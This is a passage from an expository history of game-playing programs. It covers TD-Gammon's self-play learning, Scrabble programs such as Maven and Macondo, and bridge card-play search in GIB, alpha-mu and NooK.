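- t is the number of the current position in the game, and k runs over all positions so far.
- w(t) is the value of the weight at that point.
- Y(t) is the network's estimate for position t, such as White's chance of winning.
- α is the learning rate, a small constant that limits the size of each change.
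- g(k) is the gradient, the rate at which Y(k) rises as the weight increases.
- λ is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how much the change also corrects estimates for earlier positions.

At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). For White's chance of winning, this result is 1 if White won and 0 if not.

Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance in the first position, 52% in the second and 60% in the third. For one particular weight, the gradients in the first two positions are 0.2 and 0.3. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the sum for the second position is

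0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.4,

and the weight changes by

0.1 × (0.60 − 0.52) × 0.4 = 0.0032.

If the weight was 0.2500, it becomes 0.2532. This raises the estimate for the second position by about 0.3 × 0.0032, or 0.001, a small step toward 60%. With λ = 0, only the second position would count and the weight would rise by 0.0024. Tesauro found that small values of λ worked about equally well. After 1992 he set it to 0, which halved the computation.

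The network's weights start at random values, so its early estimates are worthless and at first it can learn only from the final results. Those results improve its estimates for positions near the end of the game, which then give better targets for earlier positions. Samuel's checkers program had also learned from differences between successive scores, but it did not compare its scores with the results of its games.

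### TD-Gammon's versions

With random weights on both sides, games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit the opponent's pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played about as well as Neurogammon. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) found that self-play networks outperformed comparable ones trained on expert data. Boyan (1992) repeated the experiments for a thesis at Cambridge and confirmed that self-play worked.

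Only this first version taught itself using just the board position. From version 1.0 on, TD-Gammon combined self-play with features Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade and the chance that the opponent would hit a piece.

Version 2.0 also looked at the opponent's replies. To save time, it first scored all its own plays and kept only the best four or five. For each of these, it found the opponent's best reply to every roll and averaged the results. With five plays, it had to score about 2,100 positions instead of 8,400.

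| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Search | Opponents | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (1991) | 40 | 200,000 | 1 ply | other programs | level with Neurogammon |
| 1.0 (1991) | 80 | 300,000 | 1 ply | Robertie, Magriel, Davis | −13 in 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 40 | 800,000 | 2 ply | several leading players | −7 in 38 games |
| 2.1 (1993) | 80 | 1.5 million | 2 ply | Robertie | −1 in 40 games |
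| 3.0 (1995) | 80 | 1.5 million | 3 ply | Kazaross | +6 in 20 games |
| 3.1 (1998) | 160 | over 6 million | 3 ply | Davis | −8 in 100 games |

Some of these figures are uncertain. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives 300,000 training games for version 0.0 and both 80 and 160 hidden units for version 3.0. Other accounts give 80 hidden units for version 2.0 instead of 40.

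One mistaken double decided TD-Gammon's 1998 series against Malcolm Davis. The program lost 32 points in that game. Without it, the program would have finished 24 points ahead, but the loss has to count because the mistake was its own.

Doubling was a likely place for such a blunder, because Tesauro had left it out of the training. He added it afterward by putting the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s. Those estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more. These errors matter less for choosing a play, because the candidate plays lead to similar positions and the network tends to make the same error on all of them. If two plays are worth 0.30 and 0.27 points and the network scores them at 0.42 and 0.39, it still chooses the better one. A decision to double depends on the actual value of the position, so the same error can do much more harm.

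Tesauro and Galperin ran rollouts on IBM's parallel supercomputers, which cut the time to roughly 5 to 10 seconds per move, fast enough for live play.

### Why self-play worked so early

Researchers had largely given up on self-play by the time Tesauro tried it. A program that plays itself at a game without chance may repeat a few kinds of games and learn a strategy that works only in those. Tesauro suggested several reasons why backgammon was different.

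Backgammon suits self-teaching partly because the dice take the program into positions it would not have chosen, so it explores much more of the game. Backgammon games also always end. Pieces move backward only after a hit, so even two random players will eventually finish and give the network a result to learn from. In some other games, random players might never finish.

The values of positions also change smoothly. Moving one piece in backgammon usually changes the chance of winning only a little, so what the network learns about one position helps it evaluate similar ones. In chess, the exact value of a position is a win, a draw or a loss, and moving one pawn by one square can change it completely.

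Simple rules also work unusually well in backgammon. In its first few thousand games, the network learned mainly that single pieces are bad and that points with two or more pieces are good. Tesauro found that following these rules, without considering the rest of the position, was enough to play better than a typical human beginner. He expected similar rules to do much worse in chess or Go.

These explanations fit what happened, but the success of one program cannot show which mattered most. AlphaZero later learned shogi through self-play, so dice are not essential. However, its training added randomness to its moves and used far more computation than Tesauro had. Dice and short, decisive games probably made self-play practical on the computers of 1991.

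### The hill-climbing experiment

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested whether the learning method mattered at all. They used a network with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero, and trained it by hill climbing:

1. Copy the current champion and add small random changes to all its weights.
2. Play the copy against the champion in two pairs of games, using the same dice for both games of a pair and switching sides.
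3. If the copy wins at least three of the four games, move the champion's weights 5% of the way toward the copy's.
4. Repeat, and require more wins as training goes on.

The 5% limit kept a copy that won by luck from replacing a better champion. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert choices. The best network won about 45%. In the first attempt to repeat the experiment, only one of ten players was competitive, but all ten were competitive after Pollack and Blair changed the rule for when to require more wins.

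They argued that much of TD-Gammon's success came from the nature of backgammon. When their network played itself, each side's chance of winning usually stayed between 15% and 85% until the two sides' pieces had passed each other. So nearly every decision could still affect the result, and the network could learn from it. In Monopoly, by contrast, an early lead tends to grow.

They also claimed their networks were about as good as Tesauro's from 1992. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, checked this by playing the 1992 networks against Pubeval. The table adds a later result from *GP-Gammon* (2005), which used genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by keeping and combining the better ones.

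| Player | Training method | Games won against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| Pollack and Blair, 20 hidden units | hill climbing | 40–45% |
| Tesauro, 20 hidden units | temporal difference | 56% |
| Tesauro, 40 hidden units | temporal difference | 60% |
| GP-Gammon | genetic programming | 58% |

Tesauro estimated that each percentage point corresponded to about 35 rating points, which put his 20-unit network roughly 400 to 550 points ahead, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, the network reached 41% and its weights stayed very small. A network with such small weights behaves like a simple weighted sum, so it had apparently not learned how the value of one piece depends on the others.

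Tesauro was right about the difference in strength. The experiment still supports Pollack and Blair's broader point, because even a crude method could learn to play reasonably well through self-play. GP-Gammon's results suggest that an evolutionary method can also match Tesauro's early networks, though neither method came close to the later versions of TD-Gammon. Plaat counts TD-Gammon as an advance that came from experiment and engineering, and notes that many theoretical questions remain open.

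### New openings and later programs

TD-Gammon changed how people played. For about 30 years, experts who opened with 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a piece from the 6 point to the 5 point. The opponent could easily hit the lone piece, but if the opponent missed, the player had a good chance of making a strong blocking point. TD-Gammon rated moving a piece from the 24 point to the 23 point more highly. In 1992 Robertie published rollouts by the program that favored this play, and a few leading players tried it with success. By 1995 the older play had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

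Players had gone slightly too far. Later rollouts confirm TD-Gammon's choice for 4-1 and 5-1, but for 2-1 the two plays are close and the older one is back in favor. Rollouts have also shown that making the 2 point with an opening 6-4, which experts used to look down on, is a sound play.

Some of the program's discoveries were harder for people to see. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled double 4 and made a play that three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon later chose to advance two of the rear pieces instead. Its rollouts rated this play almost a tenth of a point better, and most experts agreed that it was better.

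Few people could use TD-Gammon because IBM kept its weights secret, except for including them in a games package for its OS/2 operating system. TD-Gammon's influence spread through JellyFish (1994), Snowie (1998) and the free program GNU Backgammon, which all used neural networks that learned from self-play. Players could now check their own games at home, and Tesauro credited these programs with greatly improving the standard of tournament play.

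eXtreme Gammon and other programs followed. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a tournament between programs in which Palamedes, by Nikolaos Papahristou, finished ahead of GNU Backgammon, though one such result can't establish which is stronger.

Neural networks were weaker at calculation than at positional judgment, almost the opposite of early chess programs. Kit Woolsey, one of the highest-rated players of the time, wrote of TD-Gammon that "its positional judgment is far better than mine". But he found that people could often do better than the program by calculating in technical positions, such as bringing pieces home past a point the opponent still held. Jay Scott's *the neural net backgammon programs* describes the same weakness in its successors.

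Players also distrust programs' judgment in long back games. These positions can require a plan that lasts dozens of moves, far beyond a three-ply search. Good programs usually avoid them in self-play, so the network trains on few of them. Rollouts help less here than elsewhere because the program may misplay the position in every simulated game.

### When did programs pass the best humans?

TD-Gammon 2.1 was about as good as the best players in 1993. Robertie thought it would be the favorite in a long session because it never got tired or careless, but he also found small errors in its endgames and doubling. Its estimated lead over him was less than a tenth of a point per game.

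The evidence from 1998 is stronger. According to rollouts of the series against Davis, TD-Gammon 3.1 lost 0.050 points per game through its plays, while Davis lost 0.183. Robertie's figure in 1993 was close to Davis's, at 0.188, so Davis probably did not play unusually badly. *Applications and Case Studies* quotes Tesauro's later analysis, which found that the program had a "lopsided advantage" over top humans in moving the pieces and a "slight edge" in doubling.

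The program's eight-point loss is consistent with this. A player with an advantage of 0.133 points per game would lead by about 13 points on average after 100 games, but luck typically moves the total by about 30 points. Over 1,000 games, that player would finish ahead about 92% of the time.

The main reason to doubt the program's lead is that the rollouts may have favored its style of play. But they would have to be wrong by more than a tenth of a point per game to erase the lead, and strong players were by then winning with ideas adopted from the programs. Backgammon programs were therefore probably superhuman by 1998, and possibly a few years earlier, though they still had weak spots and none had shown its lead in a long enough series against the best players.

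## Word lists and simulation in Scrabble

Scrabble programs had a big advantage much sooner than backgammon programs, because a computer with the full word list can find every legal play. Backgammon programs had to learn which positions were good before they could compete with strong players.

The first Scrabble programs were too slow and had too little memory for this. In the 1970s, Stuart Shapiro's group at the State University of New York in Buffalo wrote one that searched at most 2,000 words. Monty, a program on sale by 1983, had a vocabulary of 44,000 words and took about two minutes a move. Experts who reviewed it beat it consistently.

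*The World's Fastest Scrabble Program* (1988) describes a program that Appel and Jacobson wrote in 1983. It found all the legal plays, about 450 in a typical turn, in one or two seconds. Brian Sheppard, who wrote the program Maven, had to type in most of its word list from a printed dictionary. His first draft left out 2% of the words and misspelled 1%. After he checked it, eight errors remained among 95,000 words.

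### Finding every legal play

A new word must touch a tile already on the board, so Appel and Jacobson's program saves time by starting from the empty squares next to existing tiles instead of trying every word in every place. For each of these squares, it works out which letters would also make a valid word in the other direction. It can then search one row or column at a time without looking at the rest of the board.

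The program stores its word list as a graph in which each word is a path of letters from a common starting point. Appel and Jacobson's example has twelve words: CAR, CARS, CAT, CATS, DO, DOG, DOGS, DONE, EAR, EARS, EAT and EATS. Words that begin the same way share the first part of their path. The graph also merges identical endings. C and E can both be followed by AR, ARS, AT or ATS, so they lead to the same point. Merging reduces the example from 19 points to 8, and it reduced the full word list from 117,150 points to 19,853, few enough to keep in the computer's memory.

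Suppose a row contains only an A, and the player holds C, D, E, R and S. The program tries each tile in the square to the left of the A:

- C leads to A in the graph. The program can then add R to make CAR, and S to make CARS.
- D leads only to O, but the next square holds an A, so the program drops D immediately.
- E leads to A, which gives EAR and EARS.
- R and S begin no words in this list.

This graph runs only from left to right. When a word crosses the board's tiles near its end, the program has to build many possible beginnings before it knows whether they fit. *A Faster Scrabble Move Generation Algorithm* (Gordon, 1994) avoids this by storing one path for every letter in a word. Each path starts at that letter, runs back to the beginning of the word, and then continues forward from the starting letter.

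| Starting letter in CARE | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | A, R, E |
| A | A, C | R, E |
| R | R, A, C | E |
| E | E, R, A, C | – |

In Gordon's example, ABLE is already on the board, and the program places an R after it to make ABLER. It then adds A and then C before the R, and finally E after it, to make CARE. His graph was about five times as large as the older kind but let the program find plays more than twice as fast. Macondo, one of the leading Scrabble programs today, still uses it.

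### Why the highest score is not enough

The simplest strategy is to make the highest-scoring play every turn. Appel and Jacobson's program did this and averaged 377 points a side in ten games against itself. Gordon's program averaged about 389 in 1,000 games. He wrote that such a program would beat most people but would win fewer than half its games against experts, although it had a complete word list.

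Average scores are a poor measure of strength because they also depend on the opponent and on how open the board is. *Beyond Leave Tables* (2025), a post on Cesar's Blog by Macondo's developer, describes a test in which a neural network averaged 401 points a game to its opponent's 457 but still won 47% of the games. Results against people are therefore a better guide than scoring averages.

Experts beat the strategy of always making the highest-scoring play partly because they consider the tiles they keep, called the leave. A good leave raises the chance of a bingo, a play that uses all seven tiles and earns 50 extra points. Players can also give up a turn to exchange tiles. A high-scoring play may also help the opponent, for instance by making a triple-word square easier to reach. In a sample game against Jacobson, the program placed a Z in line with such a square but still won 457–379.

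### Maven's leave values

Sheppard wrote the first version of Maven in 1986. He didn't know any expert players, so he started from a simple equation:

value of a play = score + value of the leave + change in the position.

He decided he could nearly always treat the last term as zero, because both players can use any opening on the board. The main exception was direct access to a triple-word square, and even that was usually worth less than three points.

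Maven learned its leave values from self-play. It started with no information about which tiles were worth keeping, and adjusted the values to predict how many points a player would later score. The first version had about 100 values, for single tiles, duplicates and a few combinations such as Q with U. Sheppard reported that after one day of training, the program was better than the human champions of the time.

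Nigel Richards, one of the best players in history, faced a choice at the 2018 National Scrabble Championship in Buffalo that shows how the equation works. He held AELNOQT and could play QAT for 24 points or exchange O and Q. The leave values in this table are only illustrative.

| Play | Score | Tiles kept | Value of the leave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAT | 24 | ELNO | 1 | 25 |
| Exchange O and Q | 0 | AELNT | 12 | 12 |

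With these values, QAT is 13 points better. The exchange would be the right choice only if QAT scored less than 11 points.

Quackle, a free program first released in 2006, has a fast mode that works much the same way. According to *Variance Decomposition and Replication In Scrabble* (2011), this mode adds a small adjustment for the places a play opens to the opponent. *Statistical mechanics for Scrabble predicts strategy, entropy and language* (2026) warns that it can still make critical mistakes by giving the opponent easy access to triple-word squares.

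### Playing the candidates out

A fixed leave value takes no account of the current board. Maven could therefore also test its most promising plays by simulation, and by the mid-1990s computers were fast enough to do this in tournament games. For each candidate play, the program repeats these steps many times:

1. Give the opponent random tiles from those the player cannot see.
2. Make the candidate play and draw random replacements.
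3. Continue for two to four ply, choosing the later plays by score and leave.
4. Record the difference in points.

Maven then chooses the play with the best average. Sheppard thought Maven was probably the first program to use this method, which other programmers discovered independently for backgammon, poker and bridge. Unlike a full backgammon rollout, the simulation can stop after a few turns because players replace their tiles quickly.

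Maven chose plays without taking the score into account, and Sheppard found that this did little harm. Macondo instead estimates its chance of winning from the lead and the number of tiles left in the bag, so it makes riskier plays when it is behind late in the game.

Macondo's HastyBot chooses plays using only score and leave, while its BestBot adds simulation and exact analysis of the game's last few turns. BestBot wins 59–60% of games between the two but takes millions of times as long to choose a play.

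Simulation also has a weakness, because the program still chooses the simulated plays by score and leave. In one position with a lead of 139–107, HastyBot plays GUNNED, which gives the opponent several good places for a bingo, while BestBot plays GNU. But if a similar position came up inside one of BestBot's simulations, the simulated player would play GUNNED, so BestBot might misjudge the play it was testing.

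Macondo's developer has tried to fix this with a neural network trained to predict who will win. It chooses among the 15 best plays by score and leave. In 2025 the best version won 51.7% of 255,626 games against HastyBot, while scoring about 11 fewer points per game. A later version won about 52.6%, according to the release notes for Macondo (2026). These gains are small compared with what simulation adds, but a better evaluator could also improve the simulations.

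### Solving the endgame

Once the bag is empty, players can work out each other's tiles by checking which of the 100 they can't see, so Scrabble becomes a game of perfect information. Maven played this stage badly with its usual method because the method didn't plan how to block the opponent or get rid of Maven's last tiles.

Alpha-beta search was too slow on the computers Sheppard had. A typical endgame starts with about 200 legal plays, and Maven could examine only about 120 positions per search. If one player is stuck with the Q, the other's best strategy may be to play one tile at a time, which can make the game last another 14 ply.

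Sheppard turned to B*, a search method designed by Hans Berliner, who also wrote the backgammon program BKG. B* gives each play a range of possible values instead of a single score. Suppose play A will leave the player between 5 and 20 points ahead at the end, and play B between 2 and 12. The program searches further to narrow these ranges. If it finds that A is worth at least 12, it can stop without working out A's exact value, because B cannot be better.

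The method depends on accurate ranges, but in Scrabble the ranges are estimates. Macondo's developer originally planned to use B* but found that Sheppard's description lacked detail, as he explains in *Exhaustively solving Scrabble endgames using chess programming techniques* (2023), on Cesar's Blog. Macondo now searches endgames exhaustively with methods from chess. Since 2024 it has also been able to analyze positions with up to six tiles in the bag, though very slowly.

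### Working out what the opponent holds

Ordinary simulation gives the opponent random tiles, but the opponent's last play is often a clue to the tiles they kept. Just before Richards had to choose between QAT and the exchange, his opponent, Joel Sherman, exchanged two Us, which suggested that the five tiles he kept were good. They were AENST, one of the best leaves in the game.

Richards surprised the commentators by exchanging O and Q. He kept a better leave and avoided putting an A and a T on the board, where Sherman could have used them in a bingo.

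Macondo's version of April 2026 makes this kind of inference with Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Rack Inference in Macondo* (2026), on Cesar's Blog, gives the formula:

P(leave | play) ∝ P(play | leave) × P(leave).

P(leave) is the chance of drawing those tiles from the bag. To estimate P(play | leave), the program runs a short simulation from the opponent's side and checks how good the actual play would have been with those tiles. Suppose two leaves are equally likely to come from the bag, but an opponent would make the observed exchange 60% of the time with the first and 10% with the second. The probability of the first leave is 60/70, or 86%.

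When the program used these estimates in Richards's position, the exchange led to wins in 43.28% of simulated games and QAT in 43.11%. The difference was well within the margin of error, but the exchange came out ahead in about 73% of repeated runs. Without inference, QAT was better.

The benefit over whole games is surprisingly small. Macondo's developer tested programs with different amounts of information against BestBot:

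| What the program knows about the opponent's tiles | Games won |
|---|---|
| An estimate of the leave | 51.9% |
| The exact leave after every play | 53.3% |
| All seven tiles on every turn | about 62% |

Moving first is worth more than knowing exactly which tiles the opponent kept (the leave), since the player who starts wins 56–57% of games. Many players found this hard to believe until John O'Laughlin, one of Quackle's programmers, repeated the experiment and got the same result. The opponent draws new tiles so quickly that knowing the old ones soon stops being useful. A program with a better evaluation function might gain more from the information.

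The 51.9% also depends on a setting for how closely the program expects its opponent to follow the best play. The developer tried six values, and only one gave a result clearly above 50%. That result is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the six attempts. But the margins of error were close to one percentage point, so the other settings may have produced smaller gains that the tests could not detect.

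A player who expects the opponent to make inferences can also try to mislead that opponent. In *Bluffing in Scrabble*, Ballard and Chow (2025) constructed a position in which this is the best strategy. The player is behind 476–344 with two tiles in the bag, and needs a bingo next turn. The player can place DITZ in either of two spots. One sets up the bingo the player hopes to complete, and the other appears to set up a different one. The opponent can block only one of these bingos.

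If the player draws the right tile and the opponent holds the tiles that make the bluff possible, the results are as follows:

| Player's choice | Opponent blocks the apparent threat | Opponent blocks the other threat |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | tie | loss |
| Prepare the real bingo | loss | win |

A player who always or never bluffed would be easy to beat. With a win worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the player's best strategy is to bluff two-thirds of the time. The opponent should block the apparent threat two-thirds of the time. Bluffing and not bluffing then both average −1/3, so the player cannot gain by favoring either one.

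Ballard and Chow know of no Scrabble program that can randomize its plays in this way. Lacking this ability probably weakens programs very little, because the position is contrived, and even there the player has only a 1 in 72 chance of getting the tiles needed for the bluff to matter.

### Why the dates disagree

Several events could mark the start of superhuman play. *Scrabble* reports that Maven beat Adam Logan in 1998 at a conference on artificial intelligence. Quackle beat David Boys, the 1995 world champion, in 2006, though some accounts say 2007. Boys had already lost a match to a computer in 1996.

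Sheppard believed Maven's leave values had put it ahead of the champions even without simulation, which supports a much earlier date. Results from modern programs make this doubtful. HastyBot plays much like the early Maven, with leave values refined over billions of games. Its developer still guessed in 2025 that a few dozen people could beat it over 100 games, which is too many for a superhuman program. However, players have since learned from programs, so Maven may have had a bigger advantage over the champions of the 1980s.

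The case for BestBot is stronger. In 2026 its developer thought that probably no more than five people could beat it over 100 games. Mack Meller, an American grandmaster, was playing a 100-game series against it when Woogles' *Are our bots rigged* (2024) appeared. He had started badly, though the program had also been lucky. Meller later became North American champion, and said that when he was close to losing the final, he had asked himself what BestBot would do.

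Even so, BestBot's lead over the best human is probably small. If the best human would win 55% of games against HastyBot, and BestBot wins 60%, then BestBot should win about 55% against that person. The human would have about a 13% chance of winning a 100-game series. Programs had probably caught up with the best players by 1998 and are probably somewhat better now, but the published matches are too short to show when they took the lead.

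## Sampling hidden hands in bridge card play

Scrabble programs test a play by giving the opponent random tiles and continuing for a few turns. Bridge programs choose cards in a similar way, but they can play each imagined deal through to the last trick, because nothing in bridge is random after the deal. With this method, programs came close to expert level as declarer in the late 1990s, though their defense is harder to judge.

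### What declarer and the defenders can see

After the player on declarer's left leads the first card, declarer's partner puts down the dummy, the hand that everyone can see. The three active players then see 26 cards each. Declarer sees all of their own side's cards, while each defender sees the dummy and only half of the defending side's cards. Defenders therefore signal to each other through the cards they play, though declarer can see these signals too. For instance, an unnecessarily high card often shows an even number of cards in that suit.

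Until 1997 most programmers tried to copy human technique by writing programs that sorted deals into types familiar from bridge books, and the results were poor. Ginsberg (2011) reports in *GIB* that Bob Hamman, who had won the world team championship seven times, said of bridge programs in 1994, "They would have to improve to be hopeless." Ginsberg estimated that an expert was about 1.5 IMPs per deal better than an average club player, and that the world's best players were another 0.5 better. The strongest programs before his own were slightly worse than the average club player.

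### How GIB chooses a card

Matthew Ginsberg of the University of Oregon introduced GIB in 1998. To choose a card, the basic version follows three steps:

1. Deal the unseen cards at random, usually 50 times, in ways that fit the bidding and the play so far.
2. For each card it could play, solve every one of these deals double-dummy, which gives the score if everybody plays perfectly with all four hands visible.
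3. Play the card with the best average score.

In 1989, David Levy, whose group wrote the Othello program The Moor, suggested sampling the hidden hands, but GIB was the first strong bridge program to do it. Every serious competitor soon switched to similar methods.

To sample the hidden hands, GIB first turns the auction into limits on each hand, such as the number of cards in a suit, and deals cards within those limits. It then runs its own bidding rules on each deal and keeps the deals where those rules produce the bids the players actually made. This works only if GIB has a reasonable model of how the opponents bid.

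Checking every earlier card in the same way would take too long, so GIB uses Bayes' rule to weight the deals instead. Suppose West has just played low, and playing low would be a mistake on 80% of the deals in which West holds the king. If the chance that West had the king was 50% before, and West doesn't make such mistakes, it is now only 1 in 6. Deals that give West the king then count for less in the total:

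value of card m = sum over deals d of w(d) × s(m, d),

where w(d) is the weight of the deal and s(m, d) is the double-dummy score after playing m.

### Partition search

A single decision can require hundreds of double-dummy solutions, so GIB needed a very fast solver. Ordinary alpha-beta programs store positions they have already solved, in case a different order of moves reaches them again. Ginsberg's method, partition search, instead stores sets of positions that must have the same result.

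Suppose each player has two cards left, all of them spades, and North holds the two highest. North will win both tricks however the other six cards are distributed. Those cards can be distributed in 6! / (2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 ways, so one stored entry replaces 90. Bridge players use the same shorthand when they write "x" for a card too low to matter. The solver, however, marks a card as an x only after the search has proved that its rank never wins a trick.

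Ginsberg compared the two methods on 1,000 random deals of 12 to 48 cards. When the ordinary solver searched x positions, the other method searched roughly 1.57 × x^0.76, so a search of a million positions shrank to about 57,000. The ordinary solver generally could not finish full deals of 52 cards, but the other method solved them after searching an average of 18,000 positions, which took about a second.

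### GIB against experts

Ginsberg first tested GIB on Bridge Master, a commercial set of 180 declarer problems at five levels of difficulty. GIB solved 100. The paper gives a total of 33 for Bridge Baron, an older kind of program, but the counts it lists for the five levels add up to 31. GIB solved 21 of the 36 problems at the fourth level but only 12 at the third. The harder problems often depended on complicated endings, which suit an exhaustive search. Many of the easier ones required declarer to combine several chances in one plan, which GIB did badly.

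These results earned GIB an invitation to the par contest at the 1998 world championships in France, where every entrant played the same prepared problems so that the event tested card play alone. GIB joined a field of 34 of the world's best card players for twelve problems over two days. It led at the halfway mark and finished twelfth. The scoring helped it slightly because slow players lost points, and GIB took about ten minutes a deal while the humans could use up to 90. Twelve problems are too few to rank anyone precisely, but a program far below expert level would be unlikely to finish in the top half of that field.

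Ginsberg also used records from world and national championships to count how often declarers turned a makeable contract into an unmakeable one, judged double-dummy. GIB's error rate in games against itself was similar. This comparison also favors GIB a little, because a human declarer may deliberately choose a line that leaves the defenders guessing, and a double-dummy count doesn't measure the benefit of doing so.

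### Guessing the queen

The basic method has a serious flaw, which a standard problem illustrates. Declarer, sitting South, has nine certain tricks in the other suits and needs all thirteen. The spades are:

| Hand | Spades |
|---|---|
| North (dummy) | K J 10 7 |
| South (declarer) | A 9 8 6 |

The opponents have the queen and four low spades. If West has the queen, declarer can lead a low spade from South and play the jack when West plays low. If East has it, declarer can lead the jack from North and play low from South. Either play is a finesse, an attempt to win a trick while an opponent still holds a higher card. Declarer wins all four spade tricks by finessing against the opponent with the queen, but doesn't know which one has it, so the chance of success is about 50%.

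A double-dummy solver works with all four hands visible, so it finesses the queen correctly in every sampled deal. The average is therefore four tricks, and the program treats a guess with even odds as certain to succeed. If the program uses the same samples during the auction, it may bid for tricks that it has only an even chance of winning.

The error also leads to bad plays. On some deals, declarer can avoid the guess by forcing an opponent to lead spades, which gives declarer all four tricks wherever the queen is. Ginsberg's example compares four lines of play:

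| Line of play | Wins if West has the queen | Wins if East has the queen | Chance according to sampling | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finesse against West | yes | no | 50% | 50% |
| B: finesse against East | no | yes | 50% | 50% |
| C: put off the guess | if declarer guesses right | if declarer guesses right | 100% | 50% |
| D: a line that needs no guess | yes | yes | 100% | 100% |

Sampling doesn't distinguish C from D, so the program picks one of them at random. It makes the contract 75% of the time when it could have made it every time. Researchers call this error strategy fusion. The calculation combines strategies that are each right for one deal into a plan that nobody could follow, because a declarer must play the same card in all deals that look the same.

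For the same reason, sampling gives no credit for finding things out. Before touching spades, a good declarer plays the other suits to learn how many spades each opponent has. The opponent with more of them is more likely to hold the queen. *Final KO decided on slams and game swings*, an account of a match between programs, gives the chances for five missing cards: they split 3–2 on 67.8% of deals, 4–1 on 28.3% and 5–0 on 3.9%. A declarer who always knew the split, and played the longer hand for the queen, would therefore succeed with probability

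0.678 × 3/5 + 0.283 × 4/5 + 0.039 × 1 = 67%.

Declarer can't always learn the exact split, so the real gain is smaller. But a program that already rates its chance at 100% assigns no value to gathering information.

Hiding information has no value in these calculations either. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) describes a declarer with a king that East can always capture with the ace if all the cards are visible. A sampling program may discard this king as worthless. In actual play, declarer can lead a low card in the suit from dummy, and East, who can't see the king, may not play the ace, which lets the king win the trick.

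Small samples cause a separate problem because they can miss rare deals. The chance that one particular opponent has all five missing spades is about 2%, so 37% of 50-deal samples will contain no such deal. An expert guards against a bad split whenever doing so gives up nothing, but this precaution won't improve a program's calculated result if the split isn't in its sample.

### Searching for a plan that fits many deals

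Ian Frank and David Basin, who named strategy fusion, required declarer to play the same card in all deals that declarer could not tell apart. Their method could handle endings of up to about 16 cards. Ginsberg replaced the single number used to score a position with a list of the sets of deals in which declarer could make the contract. In the queen example, line C has two separate entries, "West has the queen" and "East has the queen", and declarer must choose one. Line D has a single entry that covers both. With this method, Ginsberg could solve endings of about 32 cards exactly, and GIB used an approximate version for declarer play on full deals. Its defense still relied on plain sampling.

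Alpha-mu, a search introduced by Cazenave and Ventos, works with similar lists but can stop at any time and still give an answer. It records the result of a plan as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each sampled deal and 1 for a made contract. With one deal for each position of the queen, line A is [1 0], B is [0 1] and D is [1 1]. Line C offers a choice between [1 0] and [0 1]. The program scores each line by its best row, so C gets 50% and D gets 100%.

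To find this, the search has to reach the guess. Alpha-mu plays out a fixed number of declarer's moves, using the same card in all deals that look alike, and then solves each deal double-dummy. With one move, it is the same as plain sampling. With two, it can detect that line C leads to a guess, provided the guess comes at declarer's next turn.

Keeping whole lists matters because the best choice at one point can depend on what the defenders might have done earlier. Suppose declarer makes a move to which the defenders have two replies, and there are three possible deals:

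| Defenders' reply | What declarer can then play for | Row |
|---|---|---|
| X | deal 1 | [1 0 0] |
| X | deals 2 and 3 | [0 1 1] |
| Y | deal 1 | [1 0 0] |

Declarer does best to play for deal 1 after either reply, which makes the contract in that deal whatever the defenders do. Playing for deals 2 and 3 after X looks better because it wins in two deals out of three, but defenders who know the cards would then choose X only in deal 1 and Y in the other two, and declarer would always lose. Alpha-mu finds the better plan by pairing each row for X with each row for Y and taking the lower number in every column, which gives [1 0 0] and [0 0 0]. It drops the second, which is never better, so the original move is worth 1/3. A program that kept only the row with the most wins after X would have valued the original move at zero.

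Cazenave and Ventos tested alpha-mu on no-trump contracts requiring nine tricks, where it did better than plain sampling. The program tried only to make the contract and ignored extra tricks, which is reasonable because nine tricks score 400 points, a tenth adds 30, and falling one short loses 50. In *Optimizing αμ* (2021), Cazenave, Legras and Ventos made the search faster by skipping useless branches and solving several deals at once. *Inner-Learning* (2026), a paper on card games of this type, still cites both Frank and Basin's method and alpha-mu.

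Alpha-mu assumes that the defenders can see every card. Ginsberg gave some evidence for this simplification. Defenders exchange signals, and in the championship records he examined, they made fewer double-dummy mistakes than declarers from the fourth trick on. The assumption still rules out any play that works by fooling a defender. Some programs try to allow for such plays by analyzing the deal from an opponent's seat, according to *How Robots Play*.

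### NukkAI's 2022 challenge

In March 2022 the French company NukkAI, where Ventos worked, held a two-day event in Paris for its program NooK and eight world champions. There was no auction, and the contract was always nine tricks with no trumps. NooK and the champions played the same deals as declarer against two copies of an existing bridge program, and the organizers compared their scores. The 800 deals were divided into 80 sets of ten, and NooK scored higher in 67 of the sets, or 84%.

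Each champion must have played 100 deals, though accounts differ. Brogan, in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, writes that the champions "played 800 consecutive deals", which could mean 800 each. *Bridge to Explainable AI* also describes the competitors as playing the same 800 deals. But eight people playing ten sets each gives exactly 80 sets to compare with NooK's, whereas eight people playing all 80 would have given 640. Playing 800 deals each would also have taken too long, since at five minutes a deal they would take 67 hours, while 100 would take a little over eight.

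NukkAI did not publish NooK's design, so it isn't clear how much alpha-mu contributed. Brogan credits a form of machine learning based on logical rules and probabilities, developed by Stephen Muggleton's group at Imperial College London.

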